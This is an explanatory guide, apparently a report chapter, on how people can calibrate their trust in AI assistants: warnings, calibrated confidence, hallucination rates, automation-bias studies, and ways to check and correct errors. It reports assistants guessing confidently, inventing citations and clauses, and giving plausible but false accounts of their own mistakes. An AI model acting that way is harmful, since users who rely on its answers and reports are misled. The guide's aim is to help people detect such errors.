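The introductions helped only with the version that missed requests, where acceptance averaged 5.23 among people who had seen one and 4.56 among those who hadn't. They made no significant difference to the other version, which people already felt came close to what they expected. Of the three introductions, the slider had a clear benefit, the gauge had a less certain one, and the examples had no detectable benefit. But each of these groups had only about 20 people, and the three introductions didn't differ significantly from one another. The researchers assigned each participant a version, so the slider probably helped by giving people a feeling of control rather than by changing the errors.

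The introductions made people happier with an assistant that was wrong half the time, but no faster or more accurate at handling the emails. Acceptance is different from calibrated trust, so a firm that wants its staff to catch errors needs an introduction that does more than make them happier with the assistant.

### Warning about a particular weakness

An introduction can also name a specific failure and explain what will happen when it occurs. In a driving simulator, 47 people rode in a self-driving car on a motorway. Beforehand, the experimenters told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could cause errors in the car's sensors, and that the car would then stop safely. These people also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. During the main drive, the car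 malfunctioned for some people in each group.

After the malfunction, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 out of 7 among people who hadn't received the specific warning, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had. The warning hadn't noticeably lowered trust before the drive, though a common worry is that admitting weaknesses will. The groups had only 12 and 11 people, respectively. The fall was statistically significant only in the group without the warning, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two falls differed.

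The warned group got both an explanation and some practice, and either could have helped. An earlier experiment in the same simulator suggests that practice alone isn't enough. Its participants also experienced a malfunction in their practice drive but didn't learn the cause, and their trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 when the car malfunctioned later.

A driver who already knows that reflections can cause failures learns little from one more failure of that kind. For the firm's owner, the equivalent would be a note that the assistant sometimes misreads dates in scanned contracts, so the owner should check those dates against the original.

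### What calibrated confidence means

The owner can't learn from an introduction whether the assistant has misread the date in this particular contract, so the answer itself needs to indicate how likely it is to be right. Stated confidence is how sure the assistant says it is or sounds, whether it gives a percentage or uses a phrase such as "I think". It is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so nine out of ten answers given at 90% confidence should be right.

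| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The calibrated assistant in the table has an error of zero. The overconfident one has gaps of 20, 20 and 10 points, so its error is about 17 points.

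Ten answers are too few to judge an assistant by. Even if exactly 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right in the long run, it will get eight or fewer right out of ten such answers about a quarter of the time.

Overconfidence matters because a user who believes the stated confidence will use it to decide how much to check. Suppose, as before, that a check finds 80% of errors and that catching one saves 235 minutes. If the assistant states 99% confidence in an answer, checking it is worth up to 1.9 minutes. If such answers are right only 90% of the time, the check is worth almost 19 minutes, so a user who trusts the 99% will skip many checks they should make.

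To be useful, an assistant's confidence has to be both calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call the second property discrimination. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell which answers to check.

### Confidently wrong and needlessly unsure

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. For each one, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

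The confidence was a helpful guide throughout for one group, but for two others it was misleading on five answers in a row, starting with the eleventh. One of these two groups saw wrong answers given with 70 to 100% confidence, and the other saw right answers given with 10 to 40%.

People who had seen the confidently wrong answers bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the group that was never misled. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time instead of 89%. After the misleading answers, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2. In a follow-up that varied the number of confidently wrong answers, one had no clear effect on people's bets, but three did.

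Some of that caution was justified, because five extra wrong answers made the AI less accurate. But the group that saw unconfident right answers had a more accurate AI than the comparison group, and people in it still bet less on the AI and earned only 4.2 cents per question. People can therefore benefit less from an assistant's correct answers when it sounds unsure of them.

### What readers infer from wording and length

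Most assistants don't attach a percentage to their answers, so readers have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They used answers from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o). For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies, which users normally don't see. Then 301 people read the answers and estimated the chance that each was right.

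Steyvers and colleagues compared the two by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 59 or 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. These people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

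The models contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but their written answers didn't include it. This may not hold for every model, since the research described earlier found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. A firm has to test whether its assistant's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones before relying on that confidence.

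In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers understood the phrases and adjusted their confidence accordingly. They also became more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who asks for more detail may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

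Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't get more questions right. Most participants had no expert knowledge of the subjects, so when they doubted an answer they had nothing better to replace it with. The owner, by contrast, can easily look up a doubtful notice period in the contract.

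### What the developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and to know the limits of its expertise. Anthropic also counts needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

OpenAI explained the trade-off more fully in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, it asked the model to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

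The two companies want much the same behaviour, but Anthropic frames it mainly as honesty and OpenAI gives more weight to the consequences for the user. OpenAI's ranking leaves open how sure a model should be before it answers. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. If a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above

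c / (1 + c)

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. When it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. A guess made with 60% confidence may be welcome in a pub quiz, but the owner wouldn't want one about the notice period.

### How often models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they didn't know. Its questions cover facts from business, law, health, software and other fields. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the "hallucination rate" is

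wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers are wrong.

The table gives rates for autumn 2026. The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other figures date from late October, when Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much computation the model uses for an answer.

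| Model | Effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

When the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table didn't have the right answer, they gave a wrong one at least half the time, despite their developers' published rules. Some of those answers may reflect false beliefs rather than guesses, and the formula can't separate the two. It also doesn't account for wording, so a hedged wrong answer counts the same as a confident one.

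A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it answers most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. That 57% is its hallucination rate. A model that answered only 40% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to a fifth of the rest would also be wrong on 12% of the questions, but its hallucination rate would be just 20%. The owner needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate to know how many wrong answers to expect.

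Models can guess less often without becoming less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was at least as accurate. The company changed its questions in October, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with the ones in the table. The test also measures what models remember, which is a poor guide to how often an assistant will invent a clause when it has been given the contract.

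### Disclaimers and constant hedging

Many assistants carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. One objection to such notices is that people ignore them. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded 23% of the participants in their first study for failing an attention check that asked what they had seen on the previous page, which contained only the introduction. Paid online participants may be hastier than people at work, but a line of small print under every conversation is even easier to miss than that page.

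A deeper weakness of a general notice is that it applies equally to every answer. In the earlier example of 100 outputs with five errors, checking 20 at random led to a total time of about 1,005 minutes. Suppose the assistant marks 20 outputs as doubtful, and four of the five errors are among them. Checking only those 20 reduces the total to 300 minutes.

Checking everything would still take less time, at 225 minutes, because each missed error adds 240 minutes in this example. If a missed error added only 100 minutes, checking only the marked outputs would be the better choice, at 160 minutes.

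A second objection is that hedging drives people away from correct answers. In an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants lost money after an AI sounded unsure of answers that were right. This supports the objection, but only against hedges that don't match the risk. If the assistant marked all 100 outputs as doubtful, the user would learn no more from the marks than from the small print.

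Some evidence, mostly indirect, suggests that specific warnings work better than general ones. The driving simulator study came closest to testing this, because both groups knew that the car could malfunction but only one knew how. Steyvers and colleagues showed that wording matched to each answer helped readers more than the models' ordinary explanations did, but they didn't compare it with a general disclaimer. The scheduling assistant study doesn't favor either kind of warning, because examples of the assistant's decisions did no better than a single accuracy figure.

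Designers have little evidence of this kind when they decide how much to disclose. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026), in *From Rights to Rites*, interviewed 33 people who design, build and research smart-home products. The interviewees found that full disclosure could overwhelm users and that saying nothing could feel deceptive. They tended to settle on a few permanent cues, with a fuller explanation on request.

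The seriousness of an error can help decide whether a warning belongs before use or in each answer. In the example of the 100 outputs, a missed error is so much worse than the effort of a check that checking is worthwhile for any answer with more than about a 0.85% chance of being wrong. An assistant that hedged every answer above that level would hedge almost all of them. When errors are that serious, it makes more sense to tell people before they start that they should always check notice periods against the contract. The assistant can then save its hedges for answers less certain than usual, such as a date it could barely read in a bad scan.

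## Checking the assistant's work

A warning to check notice periods against the contract helps only if the owner checks them in a way that would reveal an error. People often skip the check, and many of the checks they do make couldn't have found the error.

### Why wrong answers get through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. It often develops from sensible habits. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had been in a hurry or had thought the task too unimportant to check. One had checked the work at first, found it good, and then decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Several didn't realise they had stopped checking until they saw an error, such as a citation to an article that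 didn't exist.

Checks feel wasted because most of them find no errors. If an assistant errs 2% of the time, at least 49 checks in 50 will find nothing, on average. A person who keeps finding nothing also can't tell from that alone whether the work is good or the checks are missing errors.

An assistant's work is harder to check without expertise in the subject. A lawyer can compare an answer about a contract with what such contracts usually say. Someone without that knowledge has to rely mostly on how well the answer reads, but wrong answers also read well.

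### What wrong advice does

Someone who admits to not knowing an answer has a reason to look it up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit it when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer any question. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them, and the model in the experiments was almost always wrong.

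The table shows how often they did so. In the first three experiments and in Experiment 3, participants with AI chose whether to consult it, but in Experiment 4 its answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
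| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without in Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence.

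Participants in the paid groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment made people with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately. Their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in Experiment 2 and by similar amounts in Experiments 3 and 4. In those last two experiments, which reminded people of the payment at every question, payment also made people with access to the AI decline somewhat more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected access to AI to weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this.

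Even so, the paid participants did badly. At the rates in Experiment 2, a person with AI answered about 81% of the questions wrong and 17% right, losing 6.4 cents per question. A person without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

These experiments show how wrong advice affects people, but not how often advice is wrong, because the researchers chose questions that the model would fail. The stronger models they tried often answered all but the hardest questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. If people do, it would often be an improvement. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up, and ten cents gave them little incentive to try.

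### Professionals given faulty advice

Trained professionals are vulnerable to AI errors even in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

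The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The gap is an average over all six cases, but the faulty group's advice had errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the three where they appeared.

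People reviewing an AI's work may miss mistakes that they wouldn't have made themselves. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses to rate how worried they were about patients in past intensive-care cases. Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that the AI judged badly. When the same cases came with a misleading prediction, participants mistook emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53 to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

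A trial with pathologists had more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted the error with harmful effect. The rate of harm was 0.2% overall but 10% when the AI was wrong, so harm was rare mostly because the AI seldom erred. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half of its cases, so its result is a guide to the damage wrong advice can do, but not much of a guide to how often doctors would suffer it.

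### Checks that couldn't have found the error

The participants in these trials may not have checked the assistant's work. Dissanayake and colleagues observed people who did, having 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

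Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all, as the table shows.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
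| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more by reading and editing the code themselves. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where 23 checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its work. Such checks can give the same result whether or not the defect is there. One participant instead noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement that the code ignore capitalization. A new example with capitals failed immediately.

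Knowing Python helped participants fix the silent defects, but experience with AI agents didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself.

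After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more attentive, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who check only when they feel suspicious will soon stop checking.

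Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task. The overall 39% therefore can't be used to estimate how many real defects programmers miss.

### Answering first

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these techniques can reduce over-reliance. The simplest is to answer the question before seeing the AI's answer.

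*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study led by Orson Xu that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Those who saw its recommendation before making their own judgment deferred to it more, even if they were doctors.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, seems to point the other way. Among the trial's 70 clinicians, those who saw an AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who wrote their own first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% the clinicians averaged with ordinary reference materials. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis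 first did 8.9 points better.

The two results are compatible, because deferring to good advice helps. Everett's AI scored 87% on its own, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. Answering first protects people when the advice is wrong, but it may reduce the benefit they get when the advice is right.

The protection is also incomplete. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles before seeing advice that was right half the time. Wrong advice labelled as highly confident still lowered their accuracy. Across all the puzzles, their accuracy rose by 20 points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only two when it didn't.

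The other drawback is that the person has to do the task themselves, which may defeat the purpose of having an assistant. They can limit this by answering only the question where an error would do the most harm. For example, it takes a minute or two to find the notice period in the contract before opening the summary, and they can then compare their figure with the assistant's.

### Making a check cheap

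An assistant can make its answers easier to check by pointing to its evidence. The checking rule implies that a check that takes seconds is worth making even when an answer is unlikely to be wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied an assistant that cited medical sources in its answers. Forty-six doctors, nearly all dermatologists, answered questions alone, saw the assistant's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

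The citations carried real information. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, the assistant was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. The doctors used this information, sometimes to their cost:

| Situation | Behaviour | Citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | Switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
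| Doctor right, AI wrong | Kept their own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a source that seems to support a wrong answer is dangerous, because the reader checks it and becomes more certain of that answer.

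For the contract, the owner can ask for the clause number and exact wording, then search for that wording in the signed document, because the assistant could have invented the quotation too. The owner should also read the surrounding sentences, since an accurate quotation can leave out an exception. Citations only help check what the summary contains, so they won't lead anyone to the penalty clause it left out.

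### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge an answer, but they can also make it more persuasive. In Xu's study, explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations improve laypeople's average accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes the difference to experts being able to test an explanation against what they know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

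The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

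| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The last column doesn't support this well, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the gain came from better advice, since asking the model to reason in steps made it more accurate. The step-by-step format still did better in one analysis that adjusted for this. It had no significant advantage in another analysis, which was limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or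 wrong.

The evidence against the ranked list is stronger. A list of five possibilities may look complete, which makes it harder to think of a sixth.

Other kinds of explanation have also failed to protect people from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo this. Morey and colleagues found that highlighting the relevant vital signs did not significantly change how nurses responded to the AI's predictions.

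Explanations also take time to read. Spitzer's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain ones. An explanation is worth that time when the reader can check a step against something outside the answer. For example, the reader can look up the date and redo the calculation in "The contract ends on 31 March, so notice is due by 31 December." A step such as "Contracts of this type typically require thirty days" only makes the answer sound better, without giving the reader a specific fact to check.

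### Second opinions

A second model can draw attention to answers that need a closer look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each piece of advice. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors' reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than that of doctors who saw only the advice, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

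Such ratings cost little, but they depend on the models making different mistakes. Suppose two assistants each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the owner looks up the answer whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only two or three questions. If they share half of their errors, they will give the same wrong answer to 25. The owner will then see about 50 disagreements instead of 95, so the assistants will seem more dependable even though the owner misses ten times as many errors.

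A second opinion is also less useful if it comes from an assistant that has seen the first. In Everett's trial, the AI was supposed to analyze each case independently of the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had entered them first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The owner should therefore give the second assistant the contract and the question, but not the first assistant's answer. Asking the first assistant "Are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't provide a second opinion.

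For long tasks, the second assistant needs the record of the work as well as the result. When Wang and colleagues traced errors in failed agent runs, they concluded that a combination of controls could have addressed most of them. The controls included independent judges reading the evidence the agents had ignored, requirements fixed before the work began, and fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual files and systems. Wang and colleagues estimated this from old records, so it doesn't show how many errors the judges alone would catch.

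### Showing the AI's view only in some cases

If advice makes people lazy, sometimes hiding it might keep them working. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this in an experiment where people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate judgments. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had calibrated these probabilities against known answers.

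| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide and always see it | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see it | 74.9% |

People put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certain to be true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. But hiding the probability never produced better results than showing it, because the information improved results more than the reduced effort hurt them.

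The best arrangement used people only where the AI was unsure, with a probability between 33% and 69%. When the AI was more confident, people made the results worse by overruling it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16% were false.

Agarwal's participants relied on AI too little, while Marcoccia's relied on it far too much. The tasks may explain the difference. Agarwal's participants saw a bare number, could look for evidence and learned the right answer after each statement. Marcoccia's saw a ready-made answer to a question most of them couldn't answer on their own.

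A firm could copy the arrangement by sending only doubtful answers to a person, but it would need confidence figures as well calibrated as the researchers' were. The experiment also counted every error equally, but even a 3% chance of error in a notice period justifies checking the contract. Looking up the clause also settles the question more reliably than a web search as short as the participants' average of 47 seconds, which often can't settle it.

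The case for human judgment in this task has weakened since the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, involving people would produce only negligibly better results than letting the AI decide everything.

### Checks for three kinds of output

Before checking the assistant's work, it helps to identify the error that would do the most harm and work out what would look different if it were there. If the planned check would give the same result with or without that error, the time is better spent on a different check.

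When the owner asks a factual question, such as how much notice the firm must give to end a contract, the most likely serious error is a wrong or outdated figure. The owner can check the answer by finding the clause in the signed contract and any later amendments, and reading both the number of days and the date from which they count. For a public rule, such as a filing deadline, the owner can check the current page of the authority that sets it. Asking the assistant to confirm its answer does not verify it, and neither does opening a cited link without reading the page. Finding the same figure on another website is little better if that site and the assistant's source could both have copied it from an old source.

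Suppose the assistant builds a spreadsheet that adds up twelve monthly invoices of $1,000 in rows 2 to 13, but its formula stops at row 12. The total reads $11,000, which looks reasonable. Missing rows are a serious error because they produce no error message and make everything calculated from the total wrong too. The owner can expose the mistake by adding $500 to the last invoice, which should raise the total by $500 but won't change it. The owner can then restore the invoice and compare the total with one from outside the spreadsheet, such as the supplier's annual statement. Repeating the test with a credit note, which should lower the total, would catch a wrong sign. Scrolling through the spreadsheet to see whether the numbers look sensible would probably miss the error, and adding up rows 2 to 12 on a calculator would repeat it.

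One of Dissanayake's tasks was a billing function that should add a customer's approved charges and subtract refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds, so a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund left a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. If the agent writes the tests, the programmer should read which cases they cover and add the missing ones by hand, writing down the expected result before running the code. After the repair, the programmer reruns the refund test and the earlier ones in case the fix has broken something else.

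## Responding to a mistake

Some errors get past every check. The owner of the small firm might learn about the wrong notice period from a supplier's email, months after filing the summary. By then the owner may have used the wrong figure in a calendar, a budget and a conversation with another supplier, so correcting the summary would not be enough.

### Limiting the damage

The owner should stop the harm before working out the cause. If the ninety-day deadline hasn't passed, the owner should give notice immediately and investigate afterward. If an agent made the mistake and is still working, the owner should pause it and remove its access to whatever it damaged. It also helps to copy the files and the agent's log before any repair, because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what else went wrong.

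The owner then has to check what people did because of the wrong answer, such as drawing up a budget that assumed the firm could leave the contract in spring. The owner also has to check other work that the same fault could have affected. For example, if the assistant has summarised 40 contracts, comparing each notice period with the original takes two minutes, or 80 minutes in all. If a missed error wastes 240 minutes, as in the earlier examples, the search saves more time than it takes even if it finds only one more error.

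The search also helps to tell a slip from a pattern. Suppose the owner finds four wrong notice periods, all in the ten contracts that were scanned from paper. If scanning made no difference, the chance of all four falling among those ten would be about 1 in 435. The chance of finding some coincidence like this is higher, because the owner would have found it just as striking if all four contracts had been in French or had come from one supplier. Scanning is still the obvious cause to suspect. If the other 39 summaries had been right, a slip would be the better guess, although 39 correct summaries can't rule out an error rate of up to about 7%.

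Asking the assistant the original question again is a weaker test than it seems, because its answers can vary. The owner would need to ask it several times, each in a new conversation. If the answer is wrong every time, that suggests a fixed weakness.

If scans are the problem, the owner should read the dates in scanned contracts personally and keep using the assistant for everything else. Giving up summaries altogether would lose the time each one saves, about 24 minutes, to avoid an error that a short look at the scan would usually catch.

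### What people change after an invented answer

Some people say they respond this selectively. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online in December 2024 and January 2025, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using ChatGPT as the example. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered invented answers. 38% said they always verified the model's answers, 51% did so in some situations and 11% never did. A quarter described deciding whether to check based on the consequences of a wrong answer.

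Respondents differed in how much they changed their habits. One had gone back to "normal 'googling'" for information, while another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. A third, who learned from the survey that ChatGPT can invent answers, remembered having it summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. That person had good reason to worry about the old summaries, but checking the important ones would have helped more than quitting.

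The reported share of people who always check is probably too high, because some respondents said both that they verified everything and that they relied on summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. People also said they checked answers that looked strange, but this would not catch a wrong notice period that looks normal.

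### What the assistant should report

An assistant that discovers its own mistake, or learns of it from the user, can make the user's search much shorter. A useful report for the owner might read: "The summary gives thirty days' notice for renewal, but the contract requires ninety, so notice was due by 31 December. I also put the wrong date in your calendar and have corrected it. I haven't written to the supplier. I don't know why I gave the wrong figure. The scan is faint at that point, but I haven't tested whether that was the cause."

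The date in the second sentence matters more to the owner than any apology, because it shows whether the firm can still act. The calendar entry was safe to correct because it was the assistant's own work and easy to change back. Other repairs need the owner's permission, such as restoring yesterday's copy of a database, which would erase today's orders. The assistant also reports what it left alone, so the owner doesn't have to guess.

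The last two sentences are there because a language model's explanation of its own error is also generated text, and can be as plausible and as false as the original answer. If the assistant confidently blames the scan, the owner may check only scans and miss the same error in clean files. A possible cause is useful as long as the owner treats it as something to test.

An assistant should report a mistake as soon as possible. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* that telling people about a failure is important for calibrating their trust, whatever the timing. But timing greatly affects the damage, since a report on 30 December could have saved the owner a year of supplies.

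### How trust falls and returns

Even a prompt and accurate report of a mistake doesn't restore trust immediately. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. They tracked the recovery by asking participants after each answer to rate how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

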